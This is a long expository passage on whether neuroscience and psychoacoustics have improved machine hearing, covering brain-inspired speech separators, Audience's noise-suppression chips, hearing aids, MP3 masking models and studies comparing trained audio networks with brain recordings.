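Xiaolin Hu's group at Tsinghua University has tried to borrow from the brain, rather than from the ear as the gammatone test did, in three networks whose designs it links to particular anatomical features.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2021) described the first, A-FRCNN, in *Speech Separation Using an Asynchronous Fully Recurrent Convolutional Neural Network*. Sensory systems process information in stages, with higher stages working at coarser scales and connections running up the hierarchy, down it and within each stage. Signals take time to travel, so distant stages should exchange information later than neighbouring ones. A-FRCNN has five stages, from fine to coarse time resolution. It first updates them one by one from the bottom, then lets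 neighbours exchange information, and finally sends everything back to the bottom stage.

Hu and colleagues reached this design in steps and measured each one on Libri2Mix, a set of mixtures made from audiobooks. They did this for two ways of building the connections, one with trainable weights in all of them, which they consider the more biologically plausible, and a cheaper one:

| Version | All connections trainable (dB) | Cheaper connections (dB) |
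|---|---|---|
| All stages updated at once | 12.6 | 12.1 |
| Everything passes through the bottom stage | 15.0 | 14.6 |
| Redundant connections removed | 15.1 | 14.6 |
| Distant stages exchange information later (A-FRCNN) | 15.2 | 15.5 |

The largest gain, about 2.5 decibels, came from routing everything through the bottom stage, an idea from U-Net, a network for analysing medical images. The delay, the step with a biological argument behind it, added only 0.9 decibels in the version that needs less computation and 0.1 in the more biologically plausible one. The experiment isolates the delay's contribution well.

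The evidence that A-FRCNN outperforms other networks has also weakened. On Libri2Mix, Hu and colleagues listed A-FRCNN at 16.7 decibels and DPRNN at 14.1, but the same group's next paper listed DPRNN at 16.1. On WSJ0-2mix, they reported 18.3 for A-FRCNN and 17.4 for SuDoRM-RF, the network they had started from, which they trained themselves. *Omni-directional attention mechanism based on Mamba for speech separation* (2026) lists SuDoRM-RF at 18.9. The evidence for A-FRCNN's efficiency is stronger. A lighter variant reached 17.9 with less than a sixth of the computation that SepFormer needed to reach 20.4.

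The second network, TDANet, makes the best case for the brain. Li, Yang and Hu (2022), in *An efficient encoder-decoder architecture with top-down attention for speech separation*, started from evidence that higher areas of the brain strengthen or weaken responses in sensory areas, which helps a listener to follow one voice. TDANet adds up its features from five time resolutions and passes the sum through a transformer layer (attention followed by a small network). The result, *G*, then controls the features *F_i* at every resolution:

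$$F_i'=\sigma(\varphi(G))\odot F_i$$

*φ* stretches *G* to the right length, and *σ* squeezes each value into the range from 0 to 1, so each number acts as a gate that lets a feature through or holds it back. On the way back down, a second set of local gates lets each layer adjust the one below it. Li and colleagues removed these parts in turn and tested the results on LRS2-2Mix, which they made from BBC recordings with noise and echoes:

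| Version | Improvement (dB) |
|---|---|
| No gates | 10.1 |
| Transformer layer but no gates | 10.3 |
| Global gates | 12.4 |
| Local gates | 11.9 |
| Both | 13.2 |

The transformer layer alone adds 0.2 decibels, so nearly all the gain from the global gates depends on the top-down connections. Adding the global gates to SuDoRM-RF also raised its score from 11.0 to 11.9 with almost no extra computation. Speech recognisers improved without the top-down connections that Dusan and Rabiner recommended, but such connections clearly improve the measured performance of small separators.

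TDANet came within 0.3 decibels of SepFormer's 13.5 using about 5 per cent of the computation. Part of that saving comes from cutting the sound into 4-millisecond segments instead of SepFormer's 1-millisecond ones. When both used 4-millisecond segments, TDANet needed a fifth of SepFormer's computation and scored 1.2 decibels higher, which is still a good result for the design.

It is less clear how much of this came from neuroscience. Li and colleagues say that TDANet is not a faithful model of the auditory system and that it is unclear how the brain would implement this kind of encoder and decoder. They also list earlier networks that used gates in similar ways, such as highway networks and SENet, an image classifier. An engineer who knew those networks could have tried gates in a separator without reading about the frontal cortex. TDANet is also no longer among the best separators. It scores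 18.5 decibels on WSJ0-2mix, about 4 below the smallest SepReformer.

The third network uses video as well as sound. Video of the speakers' lips makes separation much easier, because lip movements show who is talking and when. Li, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *An Audio-Visual Speech Separation Model Inspired by Cortico-Thalamo-Cortical Circuits*, based their CTCNet on parts of the thalamus that receive both auditory and visual signals and connect with many areas of the cortex. CTCNet's auditory and visual subnetworks send features from all their levels to a single "thalamic" layer, which combines them and sends the result back. This cycle repeats several times, and the visual subnetwork stops running after the first few cycles to save computation.

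Li and colleagues report that CTCNet clearly beat earlier audio-visual separators on three datasets while using considerably fewer parameters. They conclude that imitating the anatomy of the mammalian brain has great potential for improving neural networks.

CTCNet's design supports that conclusion less than its name implies. Both subnetworks reuse the structure of A-FRCNN, which the group had found by trying many orders of information flow. Li and colleagues interpret the place where A-FRCNN's levels come together as the thalamus, so the structure came before the anatomical label. One of their control networks removes the links between neighbouring levels within each subnetwork, which tests the imitation of connections within the cortex but leaves the thalamic layer in place.

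### Mel bands for separating music

Music separators usually split a song into vocals, bass, drums and everything else. BS-RoFormer, which won the music track of a 2023 competition, cuts the spectrogram into 62 bands and uses attention both within and across them. Its designers made the low bands narrower because human hearing has finer resolution there, but set the exact widths by hand.

Wang, Lu and Won (2023), in *Mel-Band RoFormer for Music Source Separation*, replaced those bands with 60 taken from the mel scale. They used only the limits of each mel band, discarded the triangular filter shape and let small networks learn what to do with the contents. The table gives the signal-to-distortion ratio in decibels for the smaller models, which has to be read separately from the SI-SDR improvements above:

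| Bands | Vocals | Bass | Drums | Other | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set by hand | 10.78 | 11.43 | 9.61 | 7.86 | 9.92 |
| Mel | 11.21 | 9.64 | 9.91 | 7.81 | 9.64 |

Mel bands improved vocal separation by 0.43 decibels in the smaller model and by 0.58 in the larger one. Vocals were the only part that improved at both sizes. Bass became 1.8 decibels worse, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the mel scale may describe bass imperfectly. A later paper, *Mel-RoFormer for Vocal Separation and Vocal Melody Transcription* (2024), focused on the singing voice.

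The two versions differ in more than the mel scale. Only the mel version has overlapping bands, and it has 84 million parameters, compared with 72 million for the version with hand-set bands. Both use narrow bands at low frequencies, the principle that came from hearing, so the experiment cannot show whether that principle helps. A fair test would need a third version with bands of equal width.

### Separating any sound on request

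*Removing Speech, Keeping Activities* (2026) points out that speaker separators are trained to tell speakers apart, not to tell speech from the many other sounds in a home. Music separators are similarly limited because they produce a fixed set of parts.

*SAM Audio* (Shi, Tjandra and colleagues, 2025) introduced a more general separator from Meta. A user can request a sound by describing it in words, such as "dog barking", clicking on an object in a video, marking when the sound occurs, or combining these prompts. The model returns two tracks, one with the requested sound and one with everything else.

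It works by generating the answer, and it does not use a mask. A separate network first compresses the audio into a short sequence of numbers. SAM Audio then starts from random noise *x*₀ and moves it step by step towards the numbers for the requested sound, following

$$\frac{dx_t}{dt}=u(x_t,c,t;\theta)$$

where *t* runs from 0 to 1, *c* stands for the mixture and the prompts, *θ* for the network's weights, and *u* is the direction and speed that the network predicts. If one number starts at −0.4 and should end at 1.0, the ideal speed along a straight path is 1.4, and ten equal steps would each add 0.14. This method, flow matching, is closely related to the diffusion models that generate images. Shi and colleagues chose it because a prompt can have several plausible answers in a crowded recording. It also carries a risk that masks avoid, since a model that generates sound can add something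 that was never in the recording.

In tests by Shi and colleagues, SAM Audio substantially outperformed both general and specialised separators across speech, music, instruments and other sounds. Its main parts are a transformer, flow matching and a compression network, all general-purpose methods, and they trained it on large amounts of mixed audio. The prompts resemble human attention, since listeners also pick out one source and use their eyes to help. But Shi and colleagues justify prompts by the limits of fixed lists of sounds, such as vocals, bass and drums.

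Human hearing matters more in how the team scores the results. Real recordings seldom come with the clean copies that SI-SDR needs, and two outputs with similar distortion scores can sound very different. The team therefore built a test from real recordings with prompts that people had labelled. It also built an automatic scoring method that needs no clean copy and whose scores closely follow listeners' ratings.

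## Products built on models of hearing

While university groups were testing rule-based separation on sentences mixed with sirens and telephones, a Californian company called Audience built chips that used the same idea and sold hundreds of millions of them to phone makers. Audience set out to copy the auditory system stage by stage, so its record is the closest thing to a commercial test of whether neuroscience helps machine hearing.

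### Audience's chip

Lloyd Watts, who founded the company in 2000, started a doctorate at the California Institute of Technology in 1989 and joined the group of Carver Mead, who had recently built an electronic cochlea with Richard Lyon. According to MIT Technology Review, Watts continued modelling the inner ear at Interval Research, a laboratory owned by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen.

*Commercializing Auditory Neuroscience* (Watts, 2007) describes how Watts's team built real-time computer models of parts of the auditory pathway between 1998 and 2002 and checked them with the neuroscientists who had done the original experiments. Eight leading researchers took part. Watts thought that neuroscientists knew enough, and computers were fast enough, to begin a realistic model of the whole human pathway. He forecast that a large team could finish one between 2015 and 2020, but revenue from products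 would have to fund the work.

From 2002 to 2004 the company worked on speech recognition in noise, then gave it a low priority. Watts says this was because mobile phones were selling in enormous numbers and callers in noisy places wanted to be heard. He reports no recognition results, so this episode provides little evidence about whether the models would have helped a recogniser.

The design that Audience sold for phones begins with a step it called the Fast Cochlea Transform. A voice at 125 Hz produces a pulse of air every 8 milliseconds, so a conventional spectrum, updated every 10 milliseconds, can't follow the individual pulses. The Fast Cochlea Transform updates with every sample and resolves low frequencies finely enough to show each harmonic of a voice separately. Watts illustrates the benefit with speech and a loud siren, whose tracks blur together in the conventional spectrum but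 stay distinct in the Fast Cochlea Transform. The transform produces far more numbers than are needed to describe the sound. His team found this redundancy necessary for changing the spectrum heavily and still rebuilding clean speech with little delay.

The next stage labels each piece of the spectrum with its pitch, its onset time, clues to its direction, and an estimate of the steady background noise. A grouping stage then clusters pieces with similar labels into streams and follows each stream over time. This is computational auditory scene analysis, much as Hu and Wang practised it. A selection stage picks out the caller's voice, and an inverse transform turns it back into a waveform.

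Watts's own 2007 account lists several differences between Audience's technology and the brain, although he told MIT Technology Review that the technology "literally replicates the human hearing system". Audience used ordinary digital numbers on fast silicon, whereas the brain computes with spikes in slow tissue. Audience also needed an inverse transform to turn its representation back into sound for the person at the other end of the call, which the brain never does.

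With two microphones, the chip could also use a clue that a person following someone else's voice at a party doesn't have. One microphone on a phone is close to the caller's mouth and the other is further away, so the caller's voice is much louder at the first. Noise from across the street reaches both at about the same level.

The published evidence can't separate these contributions. Audience claimed 25 decibels of noise suppression, against 6 to 12 for conventional methods. In his workshop slides, also titled *Commercializing Auditory Neuroscience* (2008), Watts showed listeners' ratings of call quality at three noise levels with the chip's suppression on and off. That comparison shows whether the chip helped, but not how much the cochlear transform, the grouping rules and the second microphone each contributed. Audience doesn't seem to have published a test that replaced only the transform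 with an ordinary spectrum, which would have shown how much the transform mattered.

### Rise, loss of Apple and sale

The first phone with the chip was a Sharp model that the Japanese operator NTT DoCoMo began selling in April 2008. Later ones included Google's Nexus One, the iPhone 4 and Samsung's Galaxy S. Audience's *Amendment No. 5 to Registration Statement on Form S-1* (2012), the prospectus for its share sale, reports that the company had sold more than 160 million processors by March 2012, in over 70 phone and tablet models. Revenue rose from $5.7 million in 2009 to $97.7 million in 2011.

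Apple's manufacturers accounted for 82 per cent of Audience's revenue in 2010 and 75 per cent in 2011. Apple had begun to build Audience's design into its own chips, paying a royalty lower than the price of a separate processor. The contract did not oblige Apple to use the design in future phones or prevent it from developing a competing one.

In September 2012, four months after the share sale, Audience announced that Apple was unlikely to use its technology in the next iPhone. MacDailyNews' *Audience Inc. says Apple unlikely to use its tech in new iPhones* (2012) relays a Reuters report that the shares fell 58 per cent in after-hours trading. Audience gave no reason for Apple's decision, but told analysts that Apple had built up its own audio team. Apple's share of Audience's revenue later dropped to 5 per cent and Samsung's rose to 74 per cent, according to 451 Research's *Audience senses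 opportunity in wearables*. Samsung then cut its orders too. Audience's revenue in the first quarter of 2015 was $18.4 million, about half the figure a year earlier.

Knowles, which makes microphones for phones and parts for hearing aids, bought Audience on 1 July 2015 for about $123.5 million. Audience then held $30.5 million in cash, so Knowles paid about $93 million for the business itself. Reported prices range from $85 million to $130 million, mainly because some subtract Audience's cash and some don't. The offer announced in Knowles (2015) was about $5 a share, which valued Audience at $129 million, or $85 million after subtracting its $44 million in cash. The shares had closed at $18.86 on the day of the Apple announcement.

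Audience's success is fair evidence that a design based on hearing could compete. Several large manufacturers repeatedly chose its technology when they had alternatives, and by 2015 it had gone into more than 500 million devices. The company's later decline is weaker evidence against the design, because a supplier with one dominant customer can fail for reasons unrelated to sound quality. But Apple dropped the technology and kept selling phones, so a competent in-house team could do without whatever advantage it still had.

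The larger plan fared worse. In *Reverse-Engineering the Human Auditory Pathway*, Watts (2012) still expected profits from noise reduction to fund brain modelling through 2020, but Audience was sold in the first year of the period in which he had hoped to see the complete model. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who sat on Audience's advisory panel, made more use of Watts's early models than the phone business did.

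### Noise suppression in phones since Audience

Phones now rely on trained networks for the difficult part of reducing noise on calls. Apple says Voice Isolation, which it introduced for video calls in 2021 and extended to ordinary phone calls in 2023, uses machine learning to block background noise. Google's Clear Calling, which arrived on Pixel phones in 2022, cleans up the other person's voice.

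The companies publish little about these networks, but RNNoise, a free noise suppressor that Jean-Marc Valin released in 2017, shows how a small one can work. It divides the spectrum into 22 bands that approximate the Bark scale, and a recurrent network sets the volume of each band 100 times a second. Adjusting bands that wide can't remove noise between the harmonics of a voice, so a separate filter tuned to the voice's pitch does that. Valin used the ear's coarse frequency resolution to cut the number of volumes the network sets from several hundred to 22, which saves computation on battery-powered devices. The network learned in training what counts as noise, whereas Audience had used grouping rules to decide. RNNoise is a good example of the selective borrowing that Hermansky recommended.

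### Hearing aids

Hearing aids use more hearing science than phones do, though mostly for amplification. Hearing loss often involves damage to the outer hair cells, so the ear loses its boost for quiet sounds, but loud sounds seem about as loud as before. An aid therefore amplifies quiet sounds more than loud ones, separately in many frequency bands. Audiologists set the amount of amplification with formulas based on models of loudness and speech intelligibility. Engineers could not learn from recorded speech alone how loud a sound seems to a damaged ear.

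Hearing-aid manufacturers have turned to trained networks to remove noise. The Danish company Oticon introduced one in its More hearing aid in 2021 and said it had trained the network on 12 million sound scenes. In 2024 Phonak released the Audéo Sphere Infinio, which runs a network on a dedicated chip. According to the company, the network has 4.5 million connections, performs 7.7 billion operations a second, and improves the ratio of speech to noise by up to 10 decibels. A 10-decibel improvement would matter a great deal to people with hearing loss, but it is the manufacturer's best case.

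Listeners also need more than noise removal. In HHTM's *AI Powered Sound Bubbles* (2024), a hearing-industry podcast interview, Shyam Gollakota of the University of Washington says that hearing aids sold as "AI" essentially reduce noise and amplify speech. In a crowded restaurant they let every voice through, including the loud one at the next table.

Kamal Sen, Virginia Best and Alexander Boyd at Boston University have worked on this harder problem using a model of the brain. Their system, BOSSA ("biologically oriented sound segregation algorithm"), takes sound from a microphone at each ear and splits it into frequency bands, as the cochlea does. Each model neuron then responds most strongly to sound from one direction, based on differences in arrival time and loudness between the ears. The group based these neurons on recordings from the midbrain of the barn owl, which hunts by ear. BOSSA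 subtracts the responses of neurons tuned to other directions from those of neurons tuned to the target's direction. It smooths the resulting spikes into a time-frequency mask and applies the mask to the sound at both ears, so the listener keeps a sense of where the voice is.

An earlier version of BOSSA had helped people with normal hearing about as much as a beamformer with 16 microphones. A beamformer adds up the signals from several microphones, delaying and weighting them to reinforce sound from one direction and cancel it from others. With *M* microphones it can fully cancel at most *M* − 1 competing directions at each frequency, so one with few microphones can't fully cancel every competing voice in a crowd. In 2025 the Boston group tested BOSSA on a small group of adults with hearing loss, who had to follow one talker among several. A standard beamformer gave them no reliable benefit,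 but BOSSA clearly improved intelligibility. The university put the gain in word recognition at 40 percentage points over current hearing-aid algorithms.

BOSSA is the best recent case for a product based on the auditory brain, because it was tested with the people who would use it, on a task that existing hearing aids handle badly. But the participants heard simulated directions through headphones, and the system has to know where the target is, so in practice the wearer must face the talker. BOSSA was compared with a beamformer, and a network trained to use two microphones might have done as well.

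Gollakota's own prototype, a headset with six microphones, suggests how such a network could do it. The headset creates a "sound bubble" with a radius the wearer can set between 1 and 2 metres. The network keeps voices from inside the bubble and reduces those outside by 40 decibels or more, although sound leaking past the headphones cuts the practical reduction to 20 or 25. In tests it kept the voices of up to three people inside the bubble while others talked just as loudly outside.

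The network has to judge distance, which people do badly by ear, so there was little human skill to copy. His team didn't program in how a head changes the sound that reaches each ear. They trained the network on recordings from three or four people and on synthetic data made with a robotic head whose ears could move further apart. It then worked for dozens of new wearers without calibration. Their analysis suggested that the trained network used reflections from the wearer's head, a cue that listeners also rely on. The Washington network learned from examples some of the information about spatial hearing that BOSSA's designers had built in. Nobody seems to have tested the two on the same listeners.

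### Spiking networks and power

A hearing aid must run all day on a tiny battery, and brains use very little energy for the computation they do. Watts's 2008 slides put the brain at about a million billion operations per second for each watt, against 3 billion for the hardware of the time. One reason is that a nerve cell sends a spike only when there is something to signal, while an ordinary chip recalculates everything at every step. Neuromorphic chips, such as Intel's research chip Loihi 2, copy this property.

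In 2023 Intel started the Neuromorphic Deep Noise Suppression Challenge, which scored entries on power and delay as well as sound quality. Intel's baseline entry uses "sigma-delta" units, which send a message only when their value has changed by more than a set threshold. If the threshold is 0.1 and a unit's value goes from 0.50 to 0.52 and then to 0.70, the unit sends nothing at the second step and sends the change at the third. In many frequency bands, sound changes little from one moment to the next, so most units send nothing most of the time.

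Intel compared its entry with NsNet2, a conventional network from Microsoft, and with a network that it already used in products. SI-SNR is the variant of SI-SDR that Luo and Mesgarani used. The predicted rating comes from a model trained to imitate listeners' scores from 1 to 5, and the last column, a weighted count of operations, stands in for power:

| System | SI-SNR (dB) | Predicted rating | Operations (millions a second) |
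|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy recording | 7.62 | 2.45 | – |
| NsNet2 | 11.89 | 2.95 | 136 |
| Intel's sigma-delta network | 12.50 | 2.71 | 12 |
| Intel's product network | 12.71 | 3.09 | – |

The sigma-delta network did about a twelfth as much computation as NsNet2 and had a fifth as many weights. Its output was slightly closer to the clean speech, but its predicted listener rating was lower, so a listener might well prefer NsNet2. An ordinary processor would save much less computation, because it usually calculates the contributions of silent units anyway.

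Intel's entry borrows only the way nerve cells in general communicate, and nothing specific to hearing. Like many conventional networks, it takes an evenly spaced spectrum and predicts a mask. Spiking-FullSubNet, from a team led by researchers in Hong Kong, won the part of the challenge run in simulation. It follows the sensitivity of human hearing by processing low frequencies in finer detail than high ones, which reduces the computation needed for the upper bands. Spiking designs have so far improved the efficiency of machine hearing more than its accuracy. That is still a real contribution from neuroscience, since efficiency is the practical obstacle in hearing aids.

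### MP3 and its successors

The clearest commercial success for a model of hearing is in compressing recorded sound. A compact disc stores 44,100 samples a second for each of two channels at 16 bits a sample, or about 1.4 million bits a second. An MP3 file commonly uses 128,000 bits a second, about one-eleventh as many, and many listeners notice little difference.

MP3 became an international standard in the early 1990s. Karlheinz Brandenburg and colleagues in Germany and James Johnston at Bell Labs were among its main contributors. Compression adds noise, because storing a number with fewer bits means rounding it, and every bit removed raises the rounding noise by about 6 decibels. The trick is to put the noise where louder sounds will hide it. Johnston's version of the rule gives the loudest noise *T*, in decibels, that a sound of level *E* can hide within its own band of the Bark scale,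 numbered *b*:

$$T=E-(14.5+b)\ \text{ if the sound is a tone},\qquad T=E-5.5\ \text{ if it is noise-like}$$

In the tenth band, around 1,200 Hz, a tone at 80 decibels can hide rounding noise of up to 55.5 decibels, and keeping the noise that low takes about four bits per value. A noise-like sound at the same level can hide noise of up to 74.5 decibels, so one bit per value is nearly enough.

Masking also spreads to neighbouring bands, more strongly to higher ones than to lower ones. In a formula by Manfred Schroeder and colleagues (1979), it is about 21 decibels weaker three bands above the masking sound and about 51 decibels weaker three bands below. This fits the anatomy of the cochlea, where the wave from a low tone passes through the places that respond to high tones on its way to the apex.

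An MP3 encoder splits each short stretch of sound into 576 frequencies and groups them into bands whose widths roughly match the ear's frequency bands. It calculates a masking threshold for each band, then adjusts the rounding until the resulting noise falls below the threshold or the bits run out. The decoder needs no model of hearing because it only reverses the coding.

Johnston and Brandenburg famously demonstrated how much the model contributes by adding noise to music at only 13 decibels below the level of the music. Listeners easily heard the noise when it was spread evenly across the spectrum, but could barely detect it when its spectrum followed the masking threshold. Both versions contained the same amount of noise, so the difference came from the model of the ear, and few experiments in machine hearing test a borrowed idea so directly.

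Modelling human hearing works for music compression because people listen to the output. Storing detail that no listener can hear wastes bits, so the ear's limits define the task. In speech recognition those limits are at best a useful hint about what to discard, since a recogniser that could use sounds people can't hear would be better. Engineers working on compression also needed to know only what listeners can detect, not how hair cells produce those limits, and they could use masking thresholds that Harvey Fletcher, Eberhard Zwicker and others had measured over decades. Psychology therefore deserves most of the credit, as it did for the mel scale and the grouping rules.

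AAC followed in 1997 and refined the same scheme. Opus, which is common in internet calls, mostly builds the ear's properties into fixed rules for allocating bits, so its encoder does less calculation.

Trained networks are now used for audio coding too. SoundStream, which Neil Zeghidour and colleagues at Google described in 2021, learns both the encoder and the decoder. In listening tests its output at 3,000 bits a second scored higher than Opus at 12,000. It has no explicit masking model, but part of its training compares mel spectrograms of the original and the copy, so a simple description of hearing helps determine what counts as an error.

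A fuller description of hearing can help more. In 2020 Kai Zhen and colleagues trained a compression network with a penalty that ignored errors below the masking threshold. The network outperformed one of the same type that was twice as large and used 23 per cent more bits. With 0.9 million parameters, the smaller network roughly matched MP3 at 112,000 bits a second.

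## Whether trained networks come to resemble the auditory system

A system designed without hearing science may still come to resemble the ear. The low-frequency filters that Conv-TasNet learned were a mild example. Other researchers have looked for such resemblance more directly by comparing trained systems with recordings from nerves and brains and with listeners' mistakes.

### A code that economises on spikes

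According to the efficient coding hypothesis, sensory systems evolved to pass on as much information as possible for little energy. Smith and Lewicki (2006), in *Efficient auditory coding*, turned this idea into a calculation. They described a sound *x(t)* as a sum of short waveforms called kernels, each triggered by an idealised spike:

$$x(t)=\sum_{m}\sum_{i}s_i^m\,\phi_m(t-\tau_i^m)+\varepsilon(t)$$

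Here *φ_m* is kernel *m*, *τ* is the time of one of its spikes, *s* is the size of that spike, and *ε* is the part of the sound the spikes don't capture. The program repeatedly held the kernels fixed while it searched for a small number of spikes that closely rebuilt the sound, then reshaped the kernels to reduce the remaining error. The commentary *Neurobiology* (2006) describes the goal as the sparsest code, the one that needs the least activity.

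Smith and Lewicki compared the resulting kernels with filters measured in the auditory nerves of cats. Physiologists estimate such a filter by playing noise and averaging the sound that came just before each spike. Although the kernels were not fitted to neural data, they had the same lopsided shape as the cat's filters, with a quick rise and a slow decay, and their bandwidths grew with frequency in a similar way.

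The match depended on the training sounds. Lecture slides from UC San Diego (2018) list these as animal calls, brief noises such as cracking twigs, and steady ones such as rain. Filters learned from calls alone or environmental sounds alone matched the cat's less well than those learned from a mixture, and the researchers had to choose the mixture. Recorded English speech also produced catlike filters. Since cats did not evolve to hear English, Smith and Lewicki suggested that speech has adapted to the mammalian ear. Hermansky made a similar argument to explain why data-derived filters resemble hearing.

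Terashima and Furukawa (2018), in *Revisiting efficient coding of natural sounds in the environment*, applied Lewicki's earlier algorithm to clean recordings of voices and reproduced the match with the auditory nerve. Voices recorded in natural surroundings, however, produced much sharper filters than the nerve has, and adding simulated echoes to clean recordings caused the same mismatch. This is a problem because ears evolved among echoes, so the more realistic training data should have improved the match.

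The general pattern of filters that widen with frequency is better supported, because it has more than one justification. He, Stevenson and Escabí (2023), in *Two stages of bandwidth scaling drives efficient neural coding of natural sounds*, point out that natural sounds have less power at higher frequencies. Wider filters there collect more of the remaining power, which evens out the response along the cochlea. Similar methods have also been used to model processing beyond the ear. *A hierarchical sparse coding model predicts acoustic feature encoding* (2019) describes a network trained on speech without labels. Its lower layers responded like neurons in the inferior colliculus, and its higher layers resembled recordings from the auditory cortex.

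### Predicting brain activity from network activity

The best-known comparison of a trained network with the human brain comes from Josh McDermott's laboratory at MIT. In *A Task-Optimized Neural Network Replicates Human Auditory Behavior, Predicts Brain Responses*, Kell, Yamins and colleagues (2018) trained a network to identify the word in the middle of a two-second clip with background noise and the genre of a piece of music. They searched for the network layout that did these tasks best. The resulting network performed about as well as human listeners and made similar errors across types and levels of noise.

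They then compared the network with brain scans of eight people who had listened to 165 everyday sounds. The scanner measures the response of each voxel, a small block of tissue containing many thousands of neurons. To compare the two, researchers play the same sounds to the network and look for a weighted sum of its units that reproduces a voxel's responses. The weights *w* come from ridge regression:

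$$w=(X^{T}X+n\lambda I)^{-1}X^{T}y$$

*X* holds each unit's average activity during each sound, with a row for each of the *n* sounds and a column for each unit. The list *y* holds the voxel's responses, *I* is the identity matrix, and *λ* sets the penalty on large weights. A layer usually has more units than there are sounds, so without the penalty the regression could fit the data perfectly and still fail to predict responses to new sounds. Researchers fit the weights on 83 sounds and test them on the other 82. If predicted and measured responses have a correlation of 0.7, the raw share of variance explained is 0.7², or 0.49. Researchers then divide this by the product of the measurement's reliability and the prediction's reliability, because no model can predict noise. With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, the corrected share is 0.49/0.72, or 68 per cent.

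Kell's network predicted responses in the auditory cortex substantially better than a standard model made of hand-designed filters. Its middle layers best predicted responses in the primary auditory cortex, and its deeper layers best predicted those in the surrounding regions.

### Which networks are more brain-like

*Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* (Tuckute, Feather and colleagues, 2023), from the same laboratory, tested whether this holds for networks in general. The team took 9 public networks, including wav2vec 2.0 and SepFormer, trained 10 of its own, and compared all 19 with the scans Kell used and with scans of 20 more people.

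Fifteen of the 19 networks predicted the cortex better than the hand-designed filters, and most explained 60 to 75 per cent of the variance that any model could explain. When the researchers shuffled each network's weights within its layers, every network predicted the cortex less well than the hand-designed filters. Shuffling also removed the relation between early and late layers and inner and outer regions. The match therefore comes from training and not only from a layered design.

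About half of the public networks did worse than the hand-designed filters. All three speech recognisers among them predicted the brain less well than any of the laboratory's main networks, so good performance on an engineering task does not guarantee resemblance to the brain. Networks came closer to the brain when their training was more like a listener's experience. Training in background noise improved the match for both of the laboratory's designs. Networks trained on words, speakers and everyday sounds together gave the best match overall, even though they were slightly worse at each task than networks trained on that task alone.

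Li, Anumanchipalli and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting neural computations in the human auditory pathway using deep neural networks*, got a better result for speech recognisers. They recorded from electrodes on the brains of nine English speakers undergoing surgery or monitoring for epilepsy, who listened to about 500 sentences. Electrodes follow activity from moment to moment, whereas a scanner blurs several seconds together. The researchers compared five networks with a baseline of 208 features that speech scientists consider important, such as pitch and the type of consonant. The table shows HuBERT, a network that learns to predict hidden stretches of untranscribed speech:

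| Part of the auditory system | Source of responses | Best transformer layer (of 12) | Variance explained, relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditory nerve | Simulated | 1 | 40% more |
| Inferior colliculus | Simulated | 1 | 76% more |
| Primary auditory cortex | Recorded | 1 | 3% more (not reliable) |
| Superior temporal gyrus | Recorded | 10 | 23% more |

The first two rows are weak evidence about brains, because HuBERT was predicting the output of another computer model. The recorded data show a clear gain in the superior temporal gyrus, a region that responds strongly to speech, and none in the primary auditory cortex. The percentages are also relative to a low starting point, since a plain spectrogram explained only about 14 per cent of the variance in the superior temporal gyrus when English speakers heard English.

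The study's best evidence comes from comparing two languages. Li and colleagues trained one HuBERT on English and another on Mandarin, and added recordings from three Mandarin speakers. The English network predicted English speakers' responses to English better than their responses to Mandarin, and the Mandarin network showed the reverse pattern in Mandarin speakers. The gap was larger in the deeper layers, and predictions from spectrograms showed no such gap. From sound alone, HuBERT evidently learns something about a particular language that native speakers' brains also learn.

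The two studies seem to disagree about wav2vec 2.0, which did poorly in Tuckute's tests and well in Li's. A likely reason is that wav2vec 2.0 had trained only on speech, and Li used only sentences, while most of Tuckute's sounds were not speech. A short review in *Neural encoding of auditory processing in schizophrenia* (2026) counts self-supervised speech networks among the strongest predictors of cortical responses.

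### Why a good fit need not mean the same algorithm

Regression gives little weight to units that don't help predict brain responses, so a network could score well even if most of its units process sound very differently from the brain.

The network units chosen to predict a brain response need not do what the neurons do, because their activity only has to rise and fall with that response across the test sounds. For example, a voxel might respond to speech, and a network unit to any sound that swells and fades about four times a second. Speech does that and most other everyday sounds do not, so the unit would predict the voxel quite well in a test of everyday sounds. To tell them apart, the test would need to include something like noise that swells and fades at the same rate.

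Brain scans make the test even easier for a network to pass. Tuckute and colleagues averaged each unit's activity over the full two seconds of a sound, which discards the order of events. They also estimated that the voxels' responses to all 165 sounds varied in only about five to nine independent ways, so a network has few patterns to reproduce.

They therefore added a second measure, representational similarity analysis, which works without selecting among units. It tests whether two sounds that produce similar activity in the brain also produce similar activity in the network. Most networks again beat the hand-designed filters, but only slightly, and all fell far short of the agreement between one person's brain and the average of the others'.

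Tuckute and colleagues also mention experiments with metamers, artificial sounds or images that produce nearly the same activity in a network as a real example. People usually cannot recognise them as the same kind of thing, so a network can treat two sounds as equivalent when listeners usually would not.

Similar representations are also weak evidence of how a system learned. Kell's network and most of Tuckute's learned from labelled examples, and Tuckute and colleagues accept that animals probably do not. Li and colleagues do not claim that the cortex performs the same computations as their networks. Their transformers use sound from later in a sentence to process earlier sound, which a listener cannot do in real time.

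### Networks with a cochlea built in

Another reason for caution is that McDermott's laboratory builds a model of the cochlea by hand and trains only the later stages. This is true of Kell's network, the ten that Tuckute's team trained and the laboratory's later models. The first stage's resemblance to the auditory system was therefore designed in, and only the later stages can show convergence. Li's results avoid this problem because the wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT networks start from the raw waveform.

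Saddler and McDermott (2024), in *Models optimized for real-world tasks reveal the task-dependent necessity*, simulated 32,000 auditory nerve fibres for each ear as the fixed stage and varied the highest frequency at which spikes could keep time with the sound. They set this limit at 3,000, 1,000, 320 or 50 Hz. For each limit, they trained ten network designs to locate sounds and to recognise voices and words, all in noise. They then gave the networks the same hearing tests that people had taken.

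| Task | Loss when the limit fell from 3,000 to 50 Hz | Limits giving the most human-like behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Locating sounds | Average error 6.4 degrees larger | 1,000 Hz |
| Recognising voices | 10.5 points less accurate | 320 Hz and above |
| Recognising words | 2.1 points less accurate | 320 Hz and above |

Precise timing matters a great deal for locating sounds and recognizing voices but very little for recognizing words, which helps explain the history of speech recognition. A log-mel spectrogram with 100 frames a second can represent at most 50 fluctuations a second, so it discards about as much timing as the harshest condition in this experiment. Lyon, Seneff and Ghitza tried to restore that timing in the 1980s, but it helped little with speech recognition.

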